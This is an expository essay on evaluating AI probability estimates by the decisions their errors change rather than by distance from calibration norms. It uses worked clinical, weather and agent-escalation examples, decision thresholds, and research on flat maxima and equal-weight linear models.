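# Scoring AI reasoning errors by the decisions they change

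## Two ways to score a reasoning error

People ask AI systems to judge how likely things are, such as whether a mole is cancerous or a repair will overrun its budget. The probability a system gives may be too high or too low, clash with another of its probabilities, or change by the wrong amount when new evidence comes in. Researchers usually use norm-based scoring, which measures such an error by its distance from a rule, such as the rule that events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. The alternative, consequence-based scoring, measures the expected payoff that someone loses by acting on the error.

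The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI assistant tells a commuter the chance of rain is 60% when it is really 95%. The commuter takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50%, so they would take one either way and the error does no harm. Now suppose the same assistant tells a clinic that the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack is 1%, when it is really 3%. The clinic sends patients to hospital if the chance is above 2%, so it sends this patient home.

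The rain error is 35 percentage points and the heart attack error is two. On the common squared-error score, the rain error is about 300 times worse, but hardly anyone would want the developers to fix it first.

### Probabilities and the rules for them

The *reported probability*, p, is the probability the system states, or would state if asked. The *true probability*, q, is how often the outcome occurs among cases with the same evidence. If 3 of every 100 patients with these symptoms and test results are having a heart attack, q is 3%. A single patient either is or isn't having a heart attack, so an evaluator has to estimate q from the records of many similar patients.

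*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated system is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. To compute the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the absolute gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.10 and zero, and the ECE is 0.05.

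A model can have a low ECE without much knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a miscalibrated predictor that is more informative than a calibrated one. Someone who relies on the miscalibrated predictor does at least as well in expectation, whatever the payoffs.

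The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the outcome has true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

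The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster with the same evidence can remove. The second term is the squared difference between the reported and the true probability, which is zero only when p equals q. It is 0.1225 for the rain error and 0.0004 for the heart attack error, which explains the factor of 300.

Other norms concern how judgements fit together. *Coherence* means that judgements are consistent with one another under logic or probability theory. A system that gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains. *Bayes' rule* is the rule for how much a probability should change in light of new evidence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a well-known test of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry reproduces. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness to a night-time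 accident says the cab was Blue. The witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

The typical answer is 80%. Bayes' rule gives 41%: out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but also 17 of the 85 Green ones, and 12 out of 29 is 41%. (Some critics reject this figure, on the ground that the right answer depends on a theory of testimony that the puzzle leaves out. Scoring by a norm is only as secure as the case for applying that norm.)

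### Adding a decision

A *payoff* is the value of an action given how things turn out, and the action's *expected payoff* is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the true probabilities. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Their decision maker gets a payoff of 1 for matching the weather (umbrella on a wet day, none on a dry day) and 0 otherwise, and takes the umbrella when the forecast is above 50%. Half the days have a 20% chance of rain and half have an 80% chance, and the forecaster reports both correctly. The decision maker then matches the weather on 80% of days, for an expected payoff of 0.80.

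Two other forecasters are worse than this one. The first hedges, saying 48% on the drier days and 52% on the wetter ones. The second is right about the wetter days but says 55% on the drier ones.

| Forecast when true chance is 20% | Forecast when true chance is 80% | ECE | Brier score | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| 48% | 52% | 0.280 | 0.238 | 0.80 |
| 55% | 80% | 0.175 | 0.221 | 0.50 |

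The hedger has the worst ECE and Brier score, but its forecasts don't reduce the decision maker's payoff. The other forecaster leads people to carry umbrellas on days when it rains only 20% of the time, which lowers the payoff by 0.30.

The 50% in this example is the *decision threshold*, t, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. An error causes a *flip*, a change in the choice, when it puts the reported probability on the other side of t from the true one. The *decision loss* is the expected payoff that the decision maker gives up by acting on the reported probability instead of the true one. This loss depends on who is deciding. The hedging forecaster's errors cause no loss for someone with a 50% threshold, but someone who hates getting wet and takes an umbrella at 30% would carry it needlessly on every drier day.

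In the clinic, an unneeded hospital visit counts as a loss of 1 and a missed heart attack as a loss of 49. The *cost ratio*, how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, is 49. The two choices break even at a true probability of 2%. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 would have heart attacks and 980 would not, so the loss is 980 whether everyone goes home or everyone goes to hospital. At 3%, sending 1,000 patients home loses 1,470 and sending them to hospital loses 970. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 3% sends them home, so the decision loss is 500 per 1,000 patients, about the same as ten missed heart attacks.

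An error in updating can also change one decision but not another. A court that holds the Blue company liable if its cab was more likely than not involved will reach the wrong result if it uses 80% instead of the correct 41%. A detective deciding only whether the Blue garage is worth a visit would probably go at either probability.

### What an evaluator has to know

Norm-based scoring requires little information. To score calibration, an evaluator needs the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks already supply both, yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Coherence requires even less, because an evaluator can check it without knowing the outcome. If a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that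 it won't, the two add up to more than 100% whatever the weather turns out to be.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, show how far one can get on these terms. They put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models, asked for a probability with each answer, and computed Brier scores. One question was about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, another about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score a person could expect by guessing at random and stating 25% every time. None of this required a view on what anyone would do with the answers. For the same reason, it can't tell a hospital or a bank whether 0.103 is good enough.

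To answer that, an evaluator needs a list of the available actions, a payoff for each action under each outcome, and an assumption about how the reported probability turns into a choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for yes-or-no classifiers. It also notes that an evaluator who uses plain accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is assuming that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, even if they never state how bad each error is. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equivalent.

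In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, the benefit decision makers get from using it. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a high-quality forecast with little value.

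Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, imagine the reverse case, a weather service that is always wrong. Its accuracy is terrible, but a user who prepares for the opposite of every forecast does very well. They admit the example is contrived, and it works only for a user who has spotted the pattern. Decision loss, as defined above, instead measures the harm to a user who takes the forecast at face value.

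Frost protection shows the main practical difficulty with scoring by consequences. Fruit growers can pay to spray their trees with water, or risk losing part of the crop to frost. The ratio of the spraying cost to the potential loss generally differs between users of a forecast, and some users don't know their own ratio. The same forecast can therefore have a different decision loss for each user.

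### Accuracy is a norm too

These two methods resemble an older distinction in the psychology of judgement, Kenneth Hammond's distinction between coherence and correspondence. *The uses and abuses of the coherence* (Polonioli, 2015) quotes a definition of coherence as "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment". Correspondence is the match between a judgement and the fact it is about. Someone who gives a desert town a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of staying dry is coherent but has poor correspondence. Hammond used the distinction to sort research on human judgement. Kahneman and Tversky's work on biases mostly tested people for coherence, while Egon Brunswik had studied how accurately people judge the world around them.

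Both of Hammond's criteria are norms, so an evaluator can check either one without knowing what anybody will do. People dispute whether incoherence does much harm in practice, and there is a similar doubt about inaccuracy. The hedging forecaster's inaccuracy was harmless. High accuracy can also be useless, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a fraud detector that passes every card transaction as legitimate. Because fewer than 3% of transactions are fraudulent, the detector is right more than 97% of the time, but it never catches a fraud.

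Part of the confusion is about words. Polonioli shows that some later writers stretched "correspondence" to cover speed, evolutionary fitness and successful dealings with other people, and proposes replacing Hammond's pair with rule-based and goal-based rationality. The new pair is much closer to the contrast between norms and consequences, but not identical to it. Accuracy can itself be a goal, as it can for a scientist, but a score that measures only accuracy is norm-based whatever the scientist wants.

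### Expected loss and luck

People readily make the mistake of judging reasoning by how things turned out, and "judge reasoning by its consequences" can sound like an instruction to do that. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, found the bias again.

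Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that its evaluation must "depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Decision loss follows the same principle. Of every 100 patients sent home because of the assistant's 1% estimate, 97 are not having a heart attack. An evaluator who followed up one of them would almost certainly see a sensible discharge that saved a hospital bed. The loss of 500 per 1,000 patients appears only in the average over many patients. Good probabilities don't guarantee a good outcome in a single case either. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) notes that acting on a calibrated predictor is generally optimal only on average.

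Outcomes still count as evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that people can learn about probabilities from the outcomes of many similar decisions, and that an observer who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably infer something from a bad result. The clinic's 3%, for example, would have to come from records of earlier patients' outcomes.

The clinic's error mattered because a threshold happened to lie between 1% and 3%, and because the consequences on either side of it were very unequal. How often do errors meet both conditions, and how much do people lose when they do? If most of the errors that evaluators now measure change no decision, which errors should they test AI systems for first?

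## When a wrong probability changes the choice

The clinic's 2% threshold came from how bad each of its two possible mistakes would be. Every choice between acting and not acting has a threshold like this, and with a little algebra we can use it to calculate the loss from a wrong probability.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when the outcome doesn't occur, and M the cost of a missed case, which means not acting when it does. The right choice costs nothing. If the true probability is q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)F and not acting has an expected cost of qM. The two are equal when q is

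t = F / (F + M)

Acting has the lower expected cost only when the probability is above t. Elkan (2001) derives this rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. Elkan also points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a card company may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer.

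The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold the ratio of benefit to harm it implies. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) shows that this threshold implies that the benefit of treatment to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm to someone who wouldn't.

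In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models the same 5% decision threshold in three wordings. They told the model to act if the event's probability was above 5%, said that a missed case was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won 19 points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. Anyone minimising expected loss would make the same choice under all three.

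### What a flip costs

If the reported probability p is on the same side of t as q, the decision loss is zero. If t lies between them, the choice flips, and the decision maker loses the difference between the two expected costs:

|qM − (1 − q)F| = (F + M)|q − t|

There is no p in this formula. The report settles whether the choice flips, but the size of the loss depends on how far the truth is from the threshold. (This holds for yes-or-no choices. When the choice is an amount, such as how much stock to order, almost any error changes it a little.)

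Take F = 1 and M = 19, so that t is 5%. A system reports 3% when the truth is 8%. Not acting has an expected cost of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, and acting would have cost 0.92, so the error loses 0.6 units. Here is how that compares with some other errors:

| Reported | True | Error (points) | Does the choice flip? | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 5 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 0% | 8% | 8 | Yes | 0.6 |
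| 60% | 4% | 56 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 | No | 0 |

The size of the error does limit the loss. When an error flips the choice, the threshold t lies between the true probability p and the reported probability q. So p is no further from t than from q, and the loss can't exceed (F + M)|p − q|. In this example, the loss from a one-point error is at most 0.2 units. If the loss from a missed case were 9,999 units instead of 19, a one-point error could lead to a loss of almost 100.

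*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a student whose dropout risk is far above the threshold for offering support. The college loses 100 if it supports a student who didn't need it and 1,000 if it fails to step in before a dropout, so support is the better choice when the risk is above t = 9.1%. The student has passed none of the nine courses in the first two semesters. A model could probably misjudge this student's risk by 40 percentage points and still give the right advice.

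*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both harmful and nearly harmless errors in one system. The researchers trained a small language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it shouldn't touch. The robot makes the push if the model's estimated chance of a hazard is 23% or less. They then trained the model further on pairs of outcomes, where a judge had picked the one closer to what had happened. This inflated the hazard probabilities. In one layout the model's estimate was 36.7% when the true probability was 20.0%, so the robot did not make a push it should have made.

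Across all the layouts and pushes used in training, such wrongly rejected pushes rose from 1.7% to about 13%. The robot lost about 3% of the value of a successful push per decision, relative to using a model trained on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule. Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% recovered the loss, but choosing the new threshold required knowing the true outcome frequencies.

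The model had put some of the misplaced probability on physically impossible events, all of which counted as hazards. After the researchers removed those events and retrained it, the model still put about 29 points more probability than the comparison model on outcomes that never occurred in the case at hand, but its average loss under the fixed threshold fell to 0.6%. Most of the errors in its predicted distribution no longer affected the total chance of a hazard, which was the one number the robot compared with its threshold.

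### How many cases lie near the threshold

The loss over a population of cases is the sum of the losses from the flips. Suppose a system reports every probability three points too low and the threshold is still 5%. The calibration error is three points in any population, but the loss depends on the cases with a true probability between 5% and 8%, because only those flip. If 100 cases out of 1,000 are spread evenly over that band, they are 1.5 points from the threshold on average and lose an average of 0.3 units each, 30 in all. If all 1,000 are spread the same way, the loss is 300. If half the cases have a true probability of 4% and the rest 40%, there are no flips and no loss.

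*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a general version for AI agents that can either act on their own decision or pass it to a person. If a wrong decision costs R times as much as the person's time, the agent should act when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/R. A constant bias in the agent's estimate of that chance has the same effect as shifting the threshold. The expected cost rises as the shift grows, and it rises faster where the threshold moves past more cases.

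In one experiment, they trained a model to read its likely accuracy from the prompt and work out whether to act, then removed the accuracy figure. The model produced its own, typically between 75% and 85%, which was usually too high. This did no harm at extreme cost ratios. A ratio of 50, for example, puts the threshold at 98%, well above both the invented figure and most true ones. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, although its arithmetic was still right.

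Average bias can therefore be a poor guide to loss. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80% in these experiments, against an actual 78%. But in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. The losses from needless referrals and bad decisions add up even though errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

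If the threshold is known, a developer can focus on calibrating the score near it. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among versions of a risk score that rank patients in the same order, a version gives the greatest benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. Their recalibration methods give the most weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold. Focusing on one threshold makes less sense when users have many different ones. Scoring rules handle that case by averaging over the thresholds.

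### Overconfidence and underconfidence

An overconfident system gives probabilities that are too extreme, and an underconfident one gives probabilities too close to 50%. Either fault can cause false alarms or missed cases, depending on the threshold. The table shows what happens if an underconfident system moves every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%, and an overconfident one moves it the same amount away from 50%, stopping at 0% and 100%.

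| True probability | Underconfident report | Overconfident report | Which report causes a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0% | Underconfident, if t = 5% |
| 8% | 12.2% | 3.8% | Overconfident, if t = 5% |
| 92% | 87.8% | 96.2% | Overconfident, if t = 95% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 100% | Underconfident, if t = 95% |

At a threshold of 50%, neither system flips a decision, because squeezing or stretching probabilities uniformly around 50% leaves each one on the same side. The hedging forecaster in the umbrella example squeezed its probabilities much more and still did no harm at 50%. Hu and Wu (2024) use a similar case in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* to show that ECE can overstate the loss.

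Even the mild squeeze turns 0% into 5%, so at a 5% threshold no report falls below the threshold and the decision maker acts every time. On 1,000 cases with a true probability of 1%, acting every time loses 990 units to false alarms, while never acting would lose 190 to missed cases. The forecasts may still rank the cases perfectly, but a decision maker who takes them at face value can't use them to choose which cases to act on.

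A system's probabilities can also be consistently too high or too low. The statin calculator substantially overestimates risk, so doctors who follow the guideline give statins to some people whose true risk is below 7.5%. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, analysed how different kinds of miscalibration affect decisions. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains why the harm from each kind of error depends on the treatment threshold. Underestimates are most dangerous at thresholds below the overall rate of the disease, where using the model can be worse than treating everyone. Overestimates are most dangerous at thresholds above that rate, where using the model can be worse than treating no one.

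Hoessly also gives a test that doesn't require the true probability for any individual patient. It splits patients by whether their predicted risk is above or below the treatment threshold, t. Using the model beats treating no one if the disease rate in the group above the threshold is higher than t, and beats treating everyone if the rate in the group below it is lower than t. A simple model based on age and blood pressure failed the second part of this test on data from seriously ill hospital patients. For thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%, the patients who would have gone untreated under the model had an event rate above the threshold.

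### Checking before acting

Often there is a third option, which is to gather more information before deciding. Suppose F = 1 and M = 19 as before, and a check that always reveals the truth adds a loss of 0.38. Checking has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 19q > 0.38, which means q is above 2%. It has a lower expected loss than acting at once when 1 − q > 0.38, which means q is below 62%. The single threshold of 5% is therefore replaced by two, and the best choice is to do nothing below 2%, check between 2% and 62%, and act above 62%.

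For a perfect check with cost c, the two thresholds are c/M and 1 − c/F. They move closer together as c rises and meet at t when c reaches 0.95. That is the expected cost of either action at a true probability of 5%, where the expected loss from uncertainty is greatest, so no check is worth more than 0.95. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the medical version for tests that are risky and sometimes wrong, calling the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

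An overconfident system can cause people to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose it reports 1% when the truth is 8%. The decision maker does nothing, at an expected cost of 1.52, when a check would have settled the question at a cost of 0.38. The loss is 1.14, nearly twice the loss from the same error when no check is available. Overconfidence can also cause a skipped check at higher probabilities. If the system reports 70% when the truth is 40%, the decision maker acts at once and loses 0.22. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary checks. Reporting 3% when the truth is 0.5%, for example, results in a loss of about 0.29. But the option of checking makes some errors harmless. Reporting 4% instead of 8% changes the choice when the only options are to act or do nothing, but when a check is available, checking is the best choice at either probability.

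In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models passed up useful information even though waiting for it carried no penalty. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of observations and had nine language models decide after each one whether to wait or commit to a diagnosis. A model that never answered failed the case. Qwen3-32B committed before the evidence was sufficient in 35% of cases, and in almost all cases when it reasoned at length first. With the longer reasoning, its accuracy fell from 59% to 14% and its expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 55% to 88%. With so few right answers, an ECE that high means the model was far too confident. When the researchers made models wait until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the cases they had rushed rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

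Even when a decision maker is unsure, a check has no value if it can't change the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents that rely on stored facts. An agent might have a customer's address from sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It may be right to send routine documents there without checking, but to confirm the address before sending something valuable.

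Suppose the 0.72 is a true probability and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the check contradicts the address, the chance that the address is wrong rises from 28% to 78%. If the check confirms it, the chance falls to 4%. When a misdelivery costs less than about 1.3 times as much as not sending the item, the agent should send it even after a contradiction, so checking is pointless. When a misdelivery costs more than about 24 times as much, the agent shouldn't send it even after a confirmation, so checking is again pointless. The check can be worth paying for only between those limits. Wang and colleagues built a gate that uses this reasoning. In one test environment, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs while letting more actions go ahead.

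Passing a decision to a person works in much the same way, except that the person can be wrong too. Under the rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the model defers when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The model's least certain cases are therefore not always the ones to pass on, since the expert may do no better on them.

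The rule works only as well as the model estimates its own chance of being right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) treats a wrong automatic action as equivalent to ten human reviews, so the model should act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With this threshold, a calibrated model's loss was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to the data. A miscalibrated multilingual model's loss was 0.99, hardly less than if a person had reviewed everything. Rescaling that model's confidence reduced its loss to 0.79.

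Overconfidence seems to be the more common fault in this setting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. But models can also ask for help too often, for reasons unrelated to a wrong probability. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models compared stated numbers accurately, but picked the higher-scoring option on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials when given the accuracy and cost figures needed to decide whether to consult an expert.

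## Why small errors often cost little, and when they cost a lot

Reporting every probability a few points too low changes only some decisions. As the error grows, the total loss usually rises slowly at first, so a small error causes almost no loss and a moderate one causes little. Decision theorists call this a *flat maximum* because a graph of payoff against choice is nearly level around its highest point.

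*Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) showed that someone could depart a long way from the best policy and lose very little. This is a problem for experiments that pay people for right answers to encourage them to report what they really saw or heard, because the payments work only if wrong answers cost people something. Winterfeldt and Edwards noted that others had rediscovered the same fact "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

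### The square of the error

Suppose a decision maker has correct probabilities but acts above a wrong cutoff, u, instead of the right threshold, t. (A system that reports every probability three points too low has the same effect as correct probabilities and a cutoff three points too high.) Only the cases with a true probability between t and u flip, and each loses F + M times its distance from t, where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average loss over all cases is

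(F + M)(u − t)² / 2

Doubling the error doubles both the number of cases in which the decision changes and their average distance from the threshold, so the loss quadruples. With F = 1 and M = 19, the loss per 1,000 cases is 1 unit when reports are one point too low, 9 units when they are three points too low, and 36 units when they are six points too low.

A loss of 36 units is small compared with the roughly 9,000 that someone who never acted would lose. But the six-point error is enough to make this system worse than having no system, because someone who ignored the system and acted every time would lose only 25. With a threshold of 5%, acting is nearly always right.

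### Eight per cent or twenty-five

Winterfeldt and Edwards's best-known result uses simpler payoffs. A subject earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so the best cutoff is 50%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, that cutoff gives the right answer 75% of the time and earns an average of 0.75 cents per answer. They found that any cutoff from 25% to 75% loses at most about 8% of that.

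A cutoff of 75% flips the decision in a quarter of cases, and these are on average 12.5 points from the threshold. Each flip therefore loses an average of 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 cents. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 0.0625 cents, or 8.3% of 0.75 cents.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs the subject a cent instead of earning nothing. The best cutoff is still 50%, but the percentages change a good deal:

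| Cutoff used | Right answers | Loss if payoffs are 1 and 0 | Loss if payoffs are +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 74% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 25% or 75% | 68.8% | 8.3% | 25% |
| Picked at random each time | 66.7% | 11% | 33% |
| None (same answer every time) | 50% | 33% | 100% |

The same mistake now loses 25% instead of 8%. A subject who tosses a coin earns half a cent per answer under the first scheme and nothing under the second. That half cent makes every loss under the first scheme look small as a percentage. How flat the payoffs look in percentage terms therefore depends on where the zero of the payoff scale is, which is often arbitrary.

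Winterfeldt and Edwards were aware of this and suggested comparing a loss with the most a subject could lose without being perverse. A coin-tosser on the first scheme loses a third of the best payoff. A loss of 8.3% is a quarter of that third, so the corrected figure is 25% on either scheme.

They also pointed out that multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the percentage losses unchanged but makes every loss ten times as large. A loss of one per cent on a billion-dollar decision is ten million dollars. Decision loss doesn't depend on where zero is set, because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the difference between two choices.

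### Why the top is level

When the payoff from a choice follows a smooth curve, the slope at the highest point is zero, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lead higher. A choice that is off by a small amount e therefore loses roughly half the curvature times e². This applies both to how much stock a shop orders and to where a doctor sets a cutoff, so getting either slightly wrong usually loses very little.

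A single yes-or-no case has no such curve, since the choice either flips or doesn't. The curve appears when we average over many cases with different probabilities, and its shape depends on where those probabilities lie. On this point, Winterfeldt and Edwards held that a poor policy does less harm when a task is very easy or very hard than when it is moderately difficult.

In an easy task, where every true probability is below 10% or above 90%, any cutoff between those limits gives the same choices. In a very hard task, the true probabilities might be spread evenly between 40% and 60%. The best policy is then right only 55% of the time, and someone who ignores the evidence completely is right 50% of the time, a difference of only 5 percentage points.

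The remark is less reassuring about small errors in hard tasks. In this example, moving the cutoff from 50% to 55% loses 1.25 right answers per 100, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities are spread over the whole range. The maximum loss is lower in the hard task, but a smaller error is enough to reach it.

### Prediction formulas with the wrong weights

A second body of research found the same flatness in formulas that predict an outcome by adding up several pieces of information. Regression, the usual way to build these formulas, picks the weights that best fit past data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes asked how much worse a formula predicts when its weights aren't fitted to data.

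He and Bernard Corrigan had compared several methods in 1974. Some of their formulas had random weights, with only the direction of each variable's effect set beforehand. Others weighted every variable equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. "Regression on new cases" means the researchers fitted the weights to one group of people and tested them on another.

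| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses under a made-up formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

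Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and usually better than regression on new cases. (The grades row has two figures for human judges because students at two universities made the predictions.) Regression did clearly better at telling neurosis from psychosis, where there were 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. Dawes estimates that regression needs roughly 15 or 20 cases per variable to match equal weights. With fewer cases, the fitted weights pick up so much noise that equal weights tend to predict better.

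Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, worked out why small errors in a formula's weights reduce its accuracy so little. If every variable is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the loss is again the square of the error. A formula with a weight that is off by g explains g² less of the variance in the outcome. When the right weight is 0.9, for example, any weight from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1% of the variance.

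Wainer then supposed that the right weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, that the variables are unrelated to one another, and that someone uses 0.5 for all of them. He gives the expected loss as 1/96 of the variance per variable, but he left out a factor of two. The correct figure is 1/48, or about 2%. With three such variables, equal weights would explain 75% of the variance on average, compared with 81% for the right weights.

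The result holds only if whoever builds the formula knows whether each variable raises or lowers the outcome, and puts the variables on a common scale before adding them. Adding a raw exam score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 would amount to ignoring the grades.

The variables also must not have a strong negative correlation. Dawes notes that the results of two formulas, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are uncorrelated. This rises to 0.93 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, but falls to zero if their correlation is −0.8. The weights matter a great deal in this last kind of choice. People often face such choices because options that are worse on every count tend to drop out early, leaving only those that are good in one way and bad in another.

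*Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* similarly concludes that fitted weights help when there are few variables and plenty of reliable data, but add little when there are many variables and the data sets are small and noisy. In the second case, including every relevant variable matters more than how they are weighted.

Researchers had tended to see this insensitivity as a problem because it makes rival models hard to tell apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (Lovie and Lovie, 1986) argued that it is useful because people can pick the model that is cheapest to build or easiest to use. Its examples were credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992) describes a test of the idea at ten credit unions in the south-eastern United States. The researchers averaged the scoring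 formulas of five credit unions and applied the result to the other five. In every case, the averaged formula predicted almost as well as the one made for that credit union.

More elaborate methods also often improve only slightly on simple ones. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) compared a simple linear method from the 1930s with the best published result on each of ten data sets. He measured how much each method improved on always guessing the most common class. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement.

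That percentage has the same weakness as the 8%. On a set of image segments, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement, yet its error rate was 8.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best method. Hand credits a colleague, Willi Sauerbrei, with pointing out that the linear method's error rate is nearly six times as high. The 91% is the more useful figure if each error costs a few pence, but the nearly sixfold difference matters more if each error means a missed tumour.

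All these results are also correlations, which don't directly measure decision loss. Dawes replied to critics who raised this that most of the choices he cared about involve picking the best few from a list, such as applicants for a fixed number of places, and for that only the order matters. This is a good answer for admissions, but it doesn't help a clinic that sends in everyone above a 2% risk. The clinic needs each person's probability, and a formula with equal weights gives only a ranking until someone converts its scores into probabilities.

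### Learning from a flat curve

If a wrong cutoff barely lowers the payoff, people have little to learn from. Winterfeldt and Edwards returned to the subject in 1982, and other psychologists later used their work to predict that people will find the best cutoff more easily when the payoff curve is steeper.

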